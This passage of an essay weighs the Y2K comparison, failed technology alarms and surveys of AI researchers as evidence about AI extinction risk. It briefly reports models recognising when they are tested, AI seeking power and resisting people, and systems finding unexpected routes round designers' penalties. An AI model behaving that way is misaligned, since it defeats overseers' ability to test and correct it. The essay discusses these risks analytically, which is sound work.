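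For most systems he would have preferred "fix on failure", which means fixing a program only after it goes wrong, as programmers do with other bugs. In a later post, *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, he makes an exception for critical systems that depend on exact timing. He blames the overspending on incentives, because managers risked a lawsuit if they ignored the bug and something failed, but if they spent too much they could always say the spending had prevented problems.

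Anderson's survey is better evidence than most of this, because he wrote it up three weeks before 1 January 2000 and based it on an inventory of real equipment. Cambridge University had more than a hundred departments and about thirty colleges, with equipment ranging from particle accelerators to kitchens. Staff listed their systems and either tested them or asked the suppliers. Most systems were fine, and most of the faulty ones only needed their date reset. The university had to replace a handful, including several radiation counters and three intruder alarms. Anderson concluded that none of the bugs would have seriously affected the university even if people had ignored them until January. He noted that someone could fit a metal lock in half an hour if an electronic door system failed.

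But Anderson also found systems that would have failed without their manufacturers' software patches, including all the major capital equipment that the bug affected. A department that only installed the patches still benefited from the manufacturers' repairs. Quiggin's idle countries benefited in the same way, because their banks and factories bought hardware and software from the same international suppliers. Multinational companies also repaired their foreign sites, and the Senate committee thought that forecasters had underestimated how much this helped the host countries.

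Late starters could also copy from early ones. In 1996, repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4. Automated tools instead cut it to a few pennies, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with money from the World Bank. Engineers spent about a year testing lifts before they established that lifts had no problem, and everyone who started later could skip that work. The Senate committee suspected that outsiders had missed a rush of repairs in the last two months of 1999, some of which set the clock back a few years.

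Quiggin replies that if copying worked so well, Australia should have copied too. He is probably right about much of the Australian economy. But somebody had to do the work that others copied, and Koskinen argued that organisations with millions of lines of code, such as the large banks, could not have put off the work until 1999.

The remaining reply is that less computerised places had less to lose. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that people in developing countries were more used to coping when things went wrong. Koskinen found that many of these countries' power and telephone systems were analogue and did not use dates. Quiggin accepts this reply for very poor countries but calls it "absurd" for Italy. He adds that countries with older computers should have suffered more, since old programs were the most likely to contain the fault. The Cooperation Center's index of Y2K spending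 supports him. It runs from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden and already adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, so having fewer computers can't explain the 159-fold gap, although cheaper late repairs and less complex systems might explain part of it.

Whether the Y2K threat was real depends on the kind of system. Part of the scare was plainly false. In late 1998, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips (the small processors inside machines) to fail, but a year later tests suggested a rate of 0.001%. With perhaps 30 billion chips in use, the number of expected failures fell from at least 600 million to about 300,000. The case for the repairs is much stronger for banks, payrolls and benefit offices. Their programs calculated with dates all day, and their owners found the faulty code when they looked.

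### What a quiet night is worth as evidence

An example with invented numbers shows why the two sides argue so much about Italy. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the fault was equally likely to be grave or slight. If it was grave, thorough repairs make a quiet night 80% likely. If it was slight, a quiet night is 95% likely. After a quiet night, the probability that the fault was grave is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46%. That is barely below the initial 50%, because thorough repairs make a quiet night likely even if the fault was grave.

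In a country that repaired nothing, a quiet night would have a probability of only 0.2 if the fault was grave and 0.9 if it was slight. The probability of "grave" then falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. Statisticians measure this difference with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The ratio in favour of "slight" is about 1.2 in the repaired country and 4.5 in the unrepaired one, so a quiet night in the unrepaired country is much stronger evidence that the fault was slight.

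But this inference works only if the systems were unrepaired. Suppose that suppliers' patches and copied fixes had reached the idle country, so that even with a grave fault it had a 60% chance of a calm night. The calm then lowers the observer's probability that the fault was grave only to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. Much of the dispute between Quiggin and Koskinen is about whether the chance of a calm night despite a grave fault was nearer 20% or 60%. A sceptic also can't count Italy, Spain, Russia and South Korea as four separate tests, because if the same patches protected all of them, they would all have stayed calm together.

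The cases where nothing was done also cannot settle the whole question, because they were mostly small firms and countries with less technology, where everyone agreed the danger was lowest. No large bank seems to have left its programs unfixed and still opened as usual on 3 January 2000.

### How closely AI resembles the bug

Pinker's account of Y2K gives critics of AI warnings an example of experts who warned of disaster and were wrong. Even if he is right about Y2K, the example weakens those warnings only to the extent that the two problems are alike.

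Engineers could find the line of code that caused the Y2K bug, do the subtraction on paper and say what the program would do at midnight. Nobody can point to a line that would make a future AI act against its developers. Warnings about AI rely on reasoning about goals and on contrived tests of current models. A sceptic can fairly say that this makes the danger from AI less certain than the bug was. If the danger is real, though, not being able to trace it to a line of code also makes it harder to fix.

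Y2K had a fixed date, which the Cooperation Center thought did much to get countries working together. The date also let everyone check the forecasts. AI risk has no such date, and surviving the years since the first warnings is not a comparable test. If the systems of early 2026 could not cause a loss of control, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged, people would have survived until then whether or not later systems are dangerous. As an invented example, suppose the probability of surviving this long was 99% if later systems are dangerous and 100% if they are safe. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would lower their probability of danger from 50% to 49.7%.

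Testing was also easier for Y2K. An engineer could set a computer's clock to the last minute of 1999, and a faulty program would fail just as it would on the night. AI is harder to test because, as the safety report found, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Y2K testing had limits too, and some of Anderson's contacts in the electricity industry feared the large central systems most because nobody could test them in advance.

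Those contacts all accepted that the fault existed, but they disagreed about nearly everything else. Some thought the central systems would be easy to fix and the equipment in remote substations hopeless, while others thought the reverse. AI researchers have no comparable agreement, since LeCun and Hinton differ on whether extinction is a serious possibility at all. What happened with the chips should also make anyone cautious about expert estimates of AI risk. Engineers understood the fault well, but until they ran the tests, they overestimated the failure rate by a factor of at least 2,000.

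Y2K and AI differ most in what happens if the warning is right and people do too little. Yardeni warned of a severe recession, but wrote that he was not predicting "the end of life on planet earth". The Cooperation Center considered a few worse outcomes, such as a country reacting by mistake to a date error in a missile-warning system. Even so, people would still have been able to fix nearly everything that could have gone wrong on 1 January.

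Quiggin's argument depends on that second chance. Fix on failure is a sensible policy for a cash register, and it may be for many ordinary faults in AI products, such as a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours, but it can't work for extinction. Quiggin makes an exception for critical systems, so someone could accept everything he says about Y2K and still want precautions against the worst AI outcomes. They would have to show that those outcomes are likely enough to justify the cost, and they can't use Y2K to show that.

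His account of incentives doesn't apply well to AI either. Managers had every reason to spend too much on Y2K fixes, and no one made money by leaving the bug in place. A company that delays a powerful AI model gives up sales and perhaps its lead over competitors. Incentives could therefore make companies less cautious about AI than they should be, rather than too cautious, as they were in 1999.

### The comparison in 2026

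Writers across the political spectrum revived the comparison in the second half of 2026, with different scares in mind. Willies (2026) made it from the left in August, in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*. He grants that the bug was real but says commercial interests inflated the fear of it. In his view, companies are now doing the same with AI, using fears of mass unemployment and of falling behind to justify investment and lay-offs. He mostly criticizes the sales pitch for AI and says little about extinction beyond denying that AI has any intent of its own.

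In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up Into One Package*, published in September on the political site Hot Air, Strom (2026) applied the label to the extinction warnings. He opens by alleging "a lot of circumstantial evidence" that somebody planned the latest panic and staged the incidents behind it, but concedes that there is no direct proof. Even if the incidents were staged, the danger could still be real. In a companion piece published the same day, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped Doesn't Mean That It Can't Be Dangerous*, Strom accuses others of exaggerating but counts cyberattacks, control of information and economic harm as real dangers.

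Smith's November article has a similar tension. Its subheading is "The nation needs to modernize, but safely". That advice fits Koskinen's and the Senate committee's accounts of Y2K better than Pinker's, since many organisations replaced old systems under deadline pressure in 1999.

Noonan had drawn the opposite lesson from Y2K, and the officials of 2000 would have agreed with her about the method. Bruce McConnell, who directed the Cooperation Center, hoped that its loose network of national coordinators could be a model for other international problems. The center's final report attributes the cooperation to a common threat and to countries' dependence on one another. A bank in Stockholm gained when a bank in Milan fixed its software, because the two had to exchange payments. Cooperation is harder for rival AI developers, since each may fear that its caution will let the others get ahead.

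The way the chemical industry shared Y2K advice would be easier to copy. In mid-1999, American chemical manufacturers and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure that listed the systems at risk in a chemical plant and explained how to fix them. Plants that had not yet done anything could go straight to the few systems that mattered. AI companies could share tests for dangerous behaviour in the same way, so that a developer that started safety work late would not have to rediscover them.

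## The record of past technological alarms as evidence

Critics of AI warnings point out that people have been predicting ruin from new technology for generations and that these predictions, including those about Y2K, keep failing. They therefore expect the prediction about AI to fail too. Even if the Y2K repairs were necessary, many other cases support their argument.

### Prophecies that failed

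Pinker's list of imagined catastrophes begins with Pandora and Faust and goes on to the population bomb, suitcase nuclear bombs and grey goo. The population bomb was the fear that people would multiply faster than their food supply. CSIS notes that some writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. Terrorists have never set off a suitcase nuclear bomb. Grey goo, a scenario in which tiny self-copying machines consume all life on Earth, came from a two-paragraph thought experiment in a 1986 book by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recounts that Britain's Royal Society judged the scenario too remote to concern regulators, and that by 2004 Drexler wished he had never coined the term.

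In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) adds a century of predictions about war. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, the historian Arnold Toynbee thought the worst was still to come. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. The Cold War ended about a decade later with hardly a shot fired. Mueller thinks the alarmists then turned to Japan, China and terrorism as threats before they were "left with AI".

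Morgenthau and Toynbee knew their subjects well and were still badly wrong, so the pattern is harder to dismiss as the work of cranks. The prime minister is an odder example, because the next war killed tens of millions of people, and anyone who prepared for something terrible was not responding to a false alarm.

Pinker also argues that failed alarms recur because disaster scenarios are easy to imagine and always find an audience. If he is right, people would hear frequent warnings of doom whether or not there was any danger, so another warning is weak evidence of it.

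In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI a "moral panic", meaning a social contagion that convinces people a new technology will destroy society or the world (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). But he also wrote that a panic may inflate a legitimate concern and doesn't show that there is nothing to worry about (reproduced in Baking Pixel, *Why AI will save the world*).

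*Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes the psychologist Amy Orben, who wrote in 2020 of a "never-ending Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". She was writing about digital technology, and she blamed her own field for helping each panic along without asking whether its research did any good. Similar complaints go back at least to Socrates, who feared that writing would make learners forgetful. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous*, which cites his example, found that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe it corrupts the young. That helps to explain why panics fade. But people also get used to things that are harming them, as they did with asbestos and leaded petrol for decades.

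Twenty failed warnings don't by themselves make the risk from AI negligible. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough way to estimate the chance that the next warning is right. A person who starts with no idea how often such warnings come true, and then sees *n* of them fail and none succeed, should put that chance at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). After twenty failures it is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%, which is close to the 5% that the median AI researcher gave Grace and colleagues. It takes 998 failures to get down to 0.1%. The rule assumes that the cases are alike, and someone with good reason to think such warnings are rarely true could start with a much lower estimate.

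### Warnings that people ignored

The opposite mistake, ignoring a warning that proves correct, also has a long record. Most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) are "false negatives", in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. They include leaded petrol, mercury poisoning in Japan's Minamata Bay and a pesticide that sterilised many of the men who used it. The agency's first report, in 2001, covered asbestos, which has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from the cancer mesothelioma, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The agency chose these cases because they had gone wrong, so they can't show how often warnings come true, but they do show that some have.

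For the first report, the editors also asked industry for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second report, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation or an unfounded scare, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies, or against national reviews and journal articles where no international review existed.

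Only four cases met both conditions for a false alarm: a regulator had acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose it.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
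| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Critics had listed 28 real risks as scares, including the destruction of the ozone layer, asbestos in schools, and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer.

The conditions make false alarms hard to find, however, because any serious doubt keeps a case out of the bottom row. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier version of the study labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". That category includes both monosodium glutamate and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs. The MMR scare, in the third row, was false and frightened British parents out of vaccinating their children, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false and every undecided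 case turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47 of the 88 cases, or from about 5% to 53%.

The study's sample contains only warnings that somebody had already called false, so neither figure is the share of all warnings that prove false. The study is better evidence of how reliable the critics are. Even if Cox is right that the count of real risks is too high, ozone and asbestos show that people who call a warning a false alarm can be badly wrong.

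The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can also be a reasonable warning. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu similar to the one that killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one soldier died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of $135 million for the vaccine. About 40 million Americans had the injection before it became clear that the epidemic wasn't coming, and the programme itself caused some deaths. Hansen and Tickner still think it is "not at all obvious" that the decision was wrong, given what scientists knew and the harm another pandemic like that of 1918 would have done.

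A high rate of false alarms doesn't settle whether to act on a warning. A National Academies report describes an approach that also requires knowing the loss from each kind of mistake. Suppose heeding a warning causes a loss of 1 unit, and ignoring one that turns out to be true causes a loss of 100. If 19 of 20 warnings are false, heeding them all causes a loss of 20 units, and ignoring them all causes a loss of 100. The answer could change if precautions caused larger losses, and a long halt to AI development would cause a very large one by delaying whatever good the technology could do.

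### Choosing the reference class

The answer depends largely on the reference class, the set of past cases against which someone judges a new one. No past prophecy of human extinction has come true, but many of the hazards in the European agency's reports did, so AI extinction seems less likely when it is grouped with the prophecies than with the hazards. A New Scientist article, *Facing AI extinction* (2023), instead compares AI with the rise of human beings, whose cognitive abilities let them outcompete other species for resources and drive many to extinction. Campanella (2024) grants that overconfident predictions about AI are as old as the field, but considers the emergence of an intelligence that could marginalise humanity "as plausible as human evolution itself".

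When officials ordered the swine flu vaccine, every new flu strain they knew of had been followed by a major epidemic, but no major epidemic followed this one.

A group of past alarms is more useful as evidence when they all turned out as they did for the same reason. Famine forecasts failed largely because farmers learned to grow far more food. The grey goo forecast remains untested because nobody has built the self-replicating machines it describes. Historians still argue about how much the absence of nuclear war owes to deterrence and how much to luck. None of these reasons obviously applies to AI.

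Pinker offers a common explanation for why the prophecies failed. He credits safety-minded norms and institutions with cutting death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95% since their peak. This is the best reason for treating the failed prophecies as one group, though the explanation depends on someone surviving to learn from the harm.

Both sides of the debate cite Covid. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, warns against rushed regulation and argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He adds that there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence. Seven months earlier, as RealClearWorld (2026) reported, the founder of an AI company had told millions of readers that the disruption from AI would be "much bigger" than Covid. The virus killed millions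 of people, so it can't serve as an example of an imaginary danger. Lind's argument about regulation requires only that governments handled a real danger badly, which depends on how one judges the lockdowns.

Another difficulty is that AI changes from year to year. In an essay read aloud on the SSC Podcast, the writer Scott Alexander imagines a man testing a new drug on himself. A friend warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the man takes it and is fine. The friend gives the same warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and is wrong both times. The man concludes that his friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

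In a hypothetical example, the man might start with five equally likely possibilities: the drug first becomes deadly at 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 mg, or it is harmless at all four doses. His first dose carries a 20% risk. If he survives three doses, only the last two possibilities remain. His survival is evidence that the drug is safe, because the chance that it is harmless at all four doses has risen from 20% to 50%, but the fourth dose is also more dangerous than the first, with a 50% risk instead of 20%.

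One reader objected on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, that the example assumes what is in dispute, since everybody knows that a large enough dose of any drug will kill. Nobody knows whether the same is true of AI capability. The objection is fair, but the calculation allows for it by including the possibility that the drug is never deadly. A sceptic can give that possibility a higher starting probability and get a lower risk at every step, but the lower risk would then come from a view about AI rather than from the failed warnings.

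### Dangers missing from the record

No historian can record the extinction of humanity. A column in To Vima points out that humanity "(so far) has survived" the atom bomb and genetic engineering, but that doesn't show the risk was small. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each develop ten dangerous technologies, and each technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone. About 349 civilisations would survive all ten, and historians in each would count ten failed warnings of extinction. If the chance were only 0.1%, about 990 would survive, and their historians would also count ten failed warnings.

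The survivors may still learn something from being alive. If they started out thinking the two kinds of world equally likely, surviving would make the safer one about 2.8 times as probable as the other, because 990 is about 2.8 times 349. Philosophers dispute whether people may count their own survival as evidence in this way. The excuse applies only to extinction, however. A famine or nuclear war that killed a billion people would have left plenty of witnesses, so survivorship is no reason to discount the failure of Morgenthau's forecast.

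It is also easy to mistake a prevented disaster for a false alarm. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which producers add to bacon and ham, can form cancer-causing nitrosamines in the body. American regulators did not ban nitrites, because they also protect meat from botulism. Instead, in 1978 they required bacon producers to use less and to add compounds that block the reaction. Within a year after inspections began, nearly all bacon was free of nitrosamines at levels inspectors could confirm. Two decades later, a book on the greatest unfounded health scares included nitrites. Anyone who looked only at bacon from 1998 would have agreed, because producers had already changed how they made it.

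Mueller's own essay allows for this reply. He approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial saying that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If restraint helped keep the Cold War from becoming open war, then the people who warned about nuclear weapons may deserve some of the credit.

But when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, anyone who warned of it can claim that the warning prevented it. As with Y2K, that claim needs other evidence, such as measurements of the harm before anyone acted. Chemists could measure nitrosamines, for example. Grey goo, the feared runaway spread of self-replicating nanomachines, never happened, and no one had to do anything to prevent it.

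### Whether anyone can test a 10% warning

Mueller argues that stating a prediction as a probability makes it harder to discredit. Morgenthau made his prediction without qualification, so every peaceful year damaged his credibility. Today's alarmists are more "cagey", Mueller writes, because they give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade. If humanity survives the decade, they can claim they were "90 percent right".

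For example, suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction over the next decade at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. A decade without extinction has a probability of 0.9 on the first view and 0.999 on the second. After such a decade, the observer's confidence in the first forecaster would fall from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%. If both repeated their forecasts every ten years, it would take about 280 years without extinction for that confidence to fall to 5%. If the first forecaster had instead put the chance at 99%, it would fall to about 1% after a single decade.

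By the same arithmetic, a decade without catastrophe only slightly supports the sceptic who put the risk at 0.1%. It is still legitimate to give a probability. A surgeon who warns of a 10% risk of death hasn't made a mistake if the patient lives. A hospital can check the surgeon's estimate by seeing whether about a tenth of hundreds of such patients die, but a forecast about the next decade can't be checked this way because the decade happens only once.

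People who warn of extinction usually also make shorter-term predictions, which can be scored. Suppose the 10% forecaster's view of AI implies an 80% chance that a model will pass some difficult test within two years, while the rival's implies 20%. If a model passes, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of the first forecaster. Three independent successes would give a combined ratio of 64, raising an observer's confidence in that forecaster's view from 50% to about 98%.

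Real predictions about AI are seldom independent, so the true gain would be smaller. A good record of predicting capabilities is also weak evidence for the last step of the argument, that such systems will kill people. Someone could have predicted the mathematical proofs of November 2026 to the month and still be wrong about that step.

Everyone's past predictions should be scored. Ball (2026) says in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and fierce critic of his own field, told Pinker's class in 1976 that government surveillance was the only conceivable use for speech recognition, which people now use to dictate messages. Pinker has also been wrong more than once. For example, he later conceded that language models had refuted intuitions he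 had held about trained networks.

Many warnings are too vague to be judged right or wrong. According to Marcus, Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic employee, said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. The remark has a time limit, but because Coxon said "might", almost nothing that happens in those five years could prove it wrong.

### Who gains from alarm and from reassurance

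Many critics attribute the warnings to financial motives. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026) writes that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry says it will kill everyone, because attention brings investment. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) writes that everyone promoting that story "is selling you something", and promises readers the most magical age in history instead.

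Andreessen's version borrows from an old theory about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought drink was ruining lives, while bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal liquor. Andreessen suspects that AI regulation has both kinds of supporter. Large companies could indeed gain from rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. But alcohol was harmful regardless of whether bootleggers profited from the ban, even if the ban itself may have been a bad idea.

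The charge applies equally in the other direction. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, which would lose money if frightened governments restricted AI. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents and other evidence that some companies deliberately recruited reputable scientists to deny that their products were dangerous, whether or not they were. They suspect this is one reason so many real risks ended up on lists of false alarms. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes a debate among factions, some worried about distant dangers or present harms and others interested in revenue.

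Motive matters most when listeners have to take someone's word. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not it believed it, the warning isn't evidence about the danger, and neither is reassurance from an investor who would offer it regardless. Either statement could still be true, so listeners need evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's honesty, such as a test that outsiders can repeat.

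The AI industry's influence, which Ball blames for the extinction story, may help to explain why the story was all over the news in September 2026, but it doesn't explain where the story came from, because the story is older than the industry. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a BBC radio talk that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener warned in the 1950s that a machine able to learn would not be obliged to make the decisions people would have made.

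Some of Coxon's critics also attacked his motives, calling him a Democratic operative. Marcus thinks Coxon's forecast is absurd but found no real evidence for this accusation. In Marcus's view, Coxon's roughly three years at OpenAI and Anthropic put him in a good position to report what his colleagues believed about the danger, but some of what he says about the future is speculation or outside his expertise.

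## Surveys of AI researchers

Jacob Coxon could report only what colleagues at two AI companies believed about the danger. Critics of extinction warnings often assume that AI researchers in general are not worried, as Pinker did in 2018 when he wrote that most experts were not losing sleep. Several teams have surveyed researchers, some before Pinker wrote, and the answers depend a good deal on whom they asked and how they worded the question.

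### Early polls

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

Müller and Bostrom (2016) repeat this result in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, alongside their own poll from 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 responded. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave the worst outcome 18%.

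The four groups in the poll differed widely. The average answer was 24% among people who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, 18% among those from a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors, and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. Attendees of the first conference had the highest response rate, at 65%, and gave 72 of the 170 answers, which pulled up the overall average. Müller and Bostrom had hosted that conference, and Müller had organised the other. The 6% and 8% averages better reflect what ordinary AI researchers thought at the time, although they come from only 26 and 29 people.

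Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and lifelong critic of AI research, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's averages are too high. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied to respond, hoping to learn how they differed from those who had. Only three responded, which is too few to show whether the two groups differed.

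The headline of the security company Sophos' write-up of the poll, *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015), seems to misstate an average probability of 18% as a share of people. The average would be 18% if every respondent answered 18%, but also if 18% of them were certain of catastrophe and the rest saw no danger.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, ran a simpler poll in March 2016. On his behalf, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long and distinguished records, and 80 replied. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25%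 chose never. Etzioni reported the results in MIT Technology Review under the title "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. He had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so had counted the 67.5% who answered "more than 25 years" as unworried. Russell had given that answer and was worried. He and Dafoe wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Etzioni answered that everyone agreed on the need for data and that his article had supplied some, though those data were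 about timing.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The often-quoted 5% median comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For the 2016 and 2022 rounds, her team wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In October 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, which brought the list to about 20,000 people. The team described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents about $50 each. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%, compared with 738 replies and a rate of 17% in 2022.

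Each person got one of three questions, chosen at random, about what probability they put on something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named, and one added a time limit. Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question, modelled on Müller and Bostrom's, about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues define as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist, then divide 100% among five outcomes.

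| Cause or outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

A few high answers can make the mean three times the median. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median is 5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean is 16.3%, the total of 163 divided by ten. If the most worried researcher had answered 7% instead of 70%, the mean would drop to 10% and the median would stay at 5%.

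The median is the middle researcher's answer. The mean is more useful to someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-ten chance that an answer of 70% is correct adds seven percentage points to the overall estimate. Someone who suspects that the very high answers are careless or ideological has a reason to prefer the median.

Neither figure shows how much the researchers disagree, or how unsure many of them are. On the fourth question, one in ten gave the worst outcome at least a 25% chance, while 42% gave it less than 5%. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. More than half of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

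In the second row of the table, people asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher figures on average than people asked about extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of those ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but with samples this large, chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a hundred. Perhaps a disaster is easier to imagine when the question names a cause.

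The fourth row is also strange, because its mean is much lower than the first row's. One would expect it to be higher, since the question assumes that very powerful AI will exist and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. Having to share out 100% may have reminded people of the good outcomes, or some may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. The survey doesn't show whether researchers' average estimate is nearer 9% or 16%. It is safer to say that the typical researcher gives at least 5%, since the median has never been below that on any of these questions in any round.

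Question wording affected the forecast dates even more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but the equivalent date for every occupation was 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the two dates differ.

The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Respondents asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of being feasible put it about 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability by each of several fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. The estimates of extinction risk deserve the same caution, and the true risk could be well above or well below them.

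Researchers' view of the risk has changed surprisingly little. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which spanned the launch of ChatGPT, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that many respondents write "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and that only a calamity would change their answer.

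Other answers are easier to interpret because they don't require a probability. In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Grace and colleagues also summarised Russell's warning that a highly advanced system may follow its instructions exactly and still not do what people wanted. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, though most did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Respondents were split on the pace of progress over the next five years, with 35% preferring it slower and 38% preferring it faster.

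The team also asked which of eleven traits at least some leading AI systems would have by 2043. The median respondent gave only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. This offers Pinker some support, because power-seeking is central to the argument that a machine might resist people to achieve its goal. But 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which is how the coffee robot gets round its designer's penalties.

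AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer figures, and Grace replied that the results should be out soon. She said the same in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that October. The latest published figures in the series are therefore three years old and predate the advances of 2025 and 2026, which may have changed researchers' minds.

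### What worries researchers most

A survey by University College London (UCL) seems to show the opposite. In summer 2024 a UCL team surveyed AI researchers in more than 90 countries, and UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) analyses 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, as Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4% and "alignment and control" 4.0%. The article answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not".

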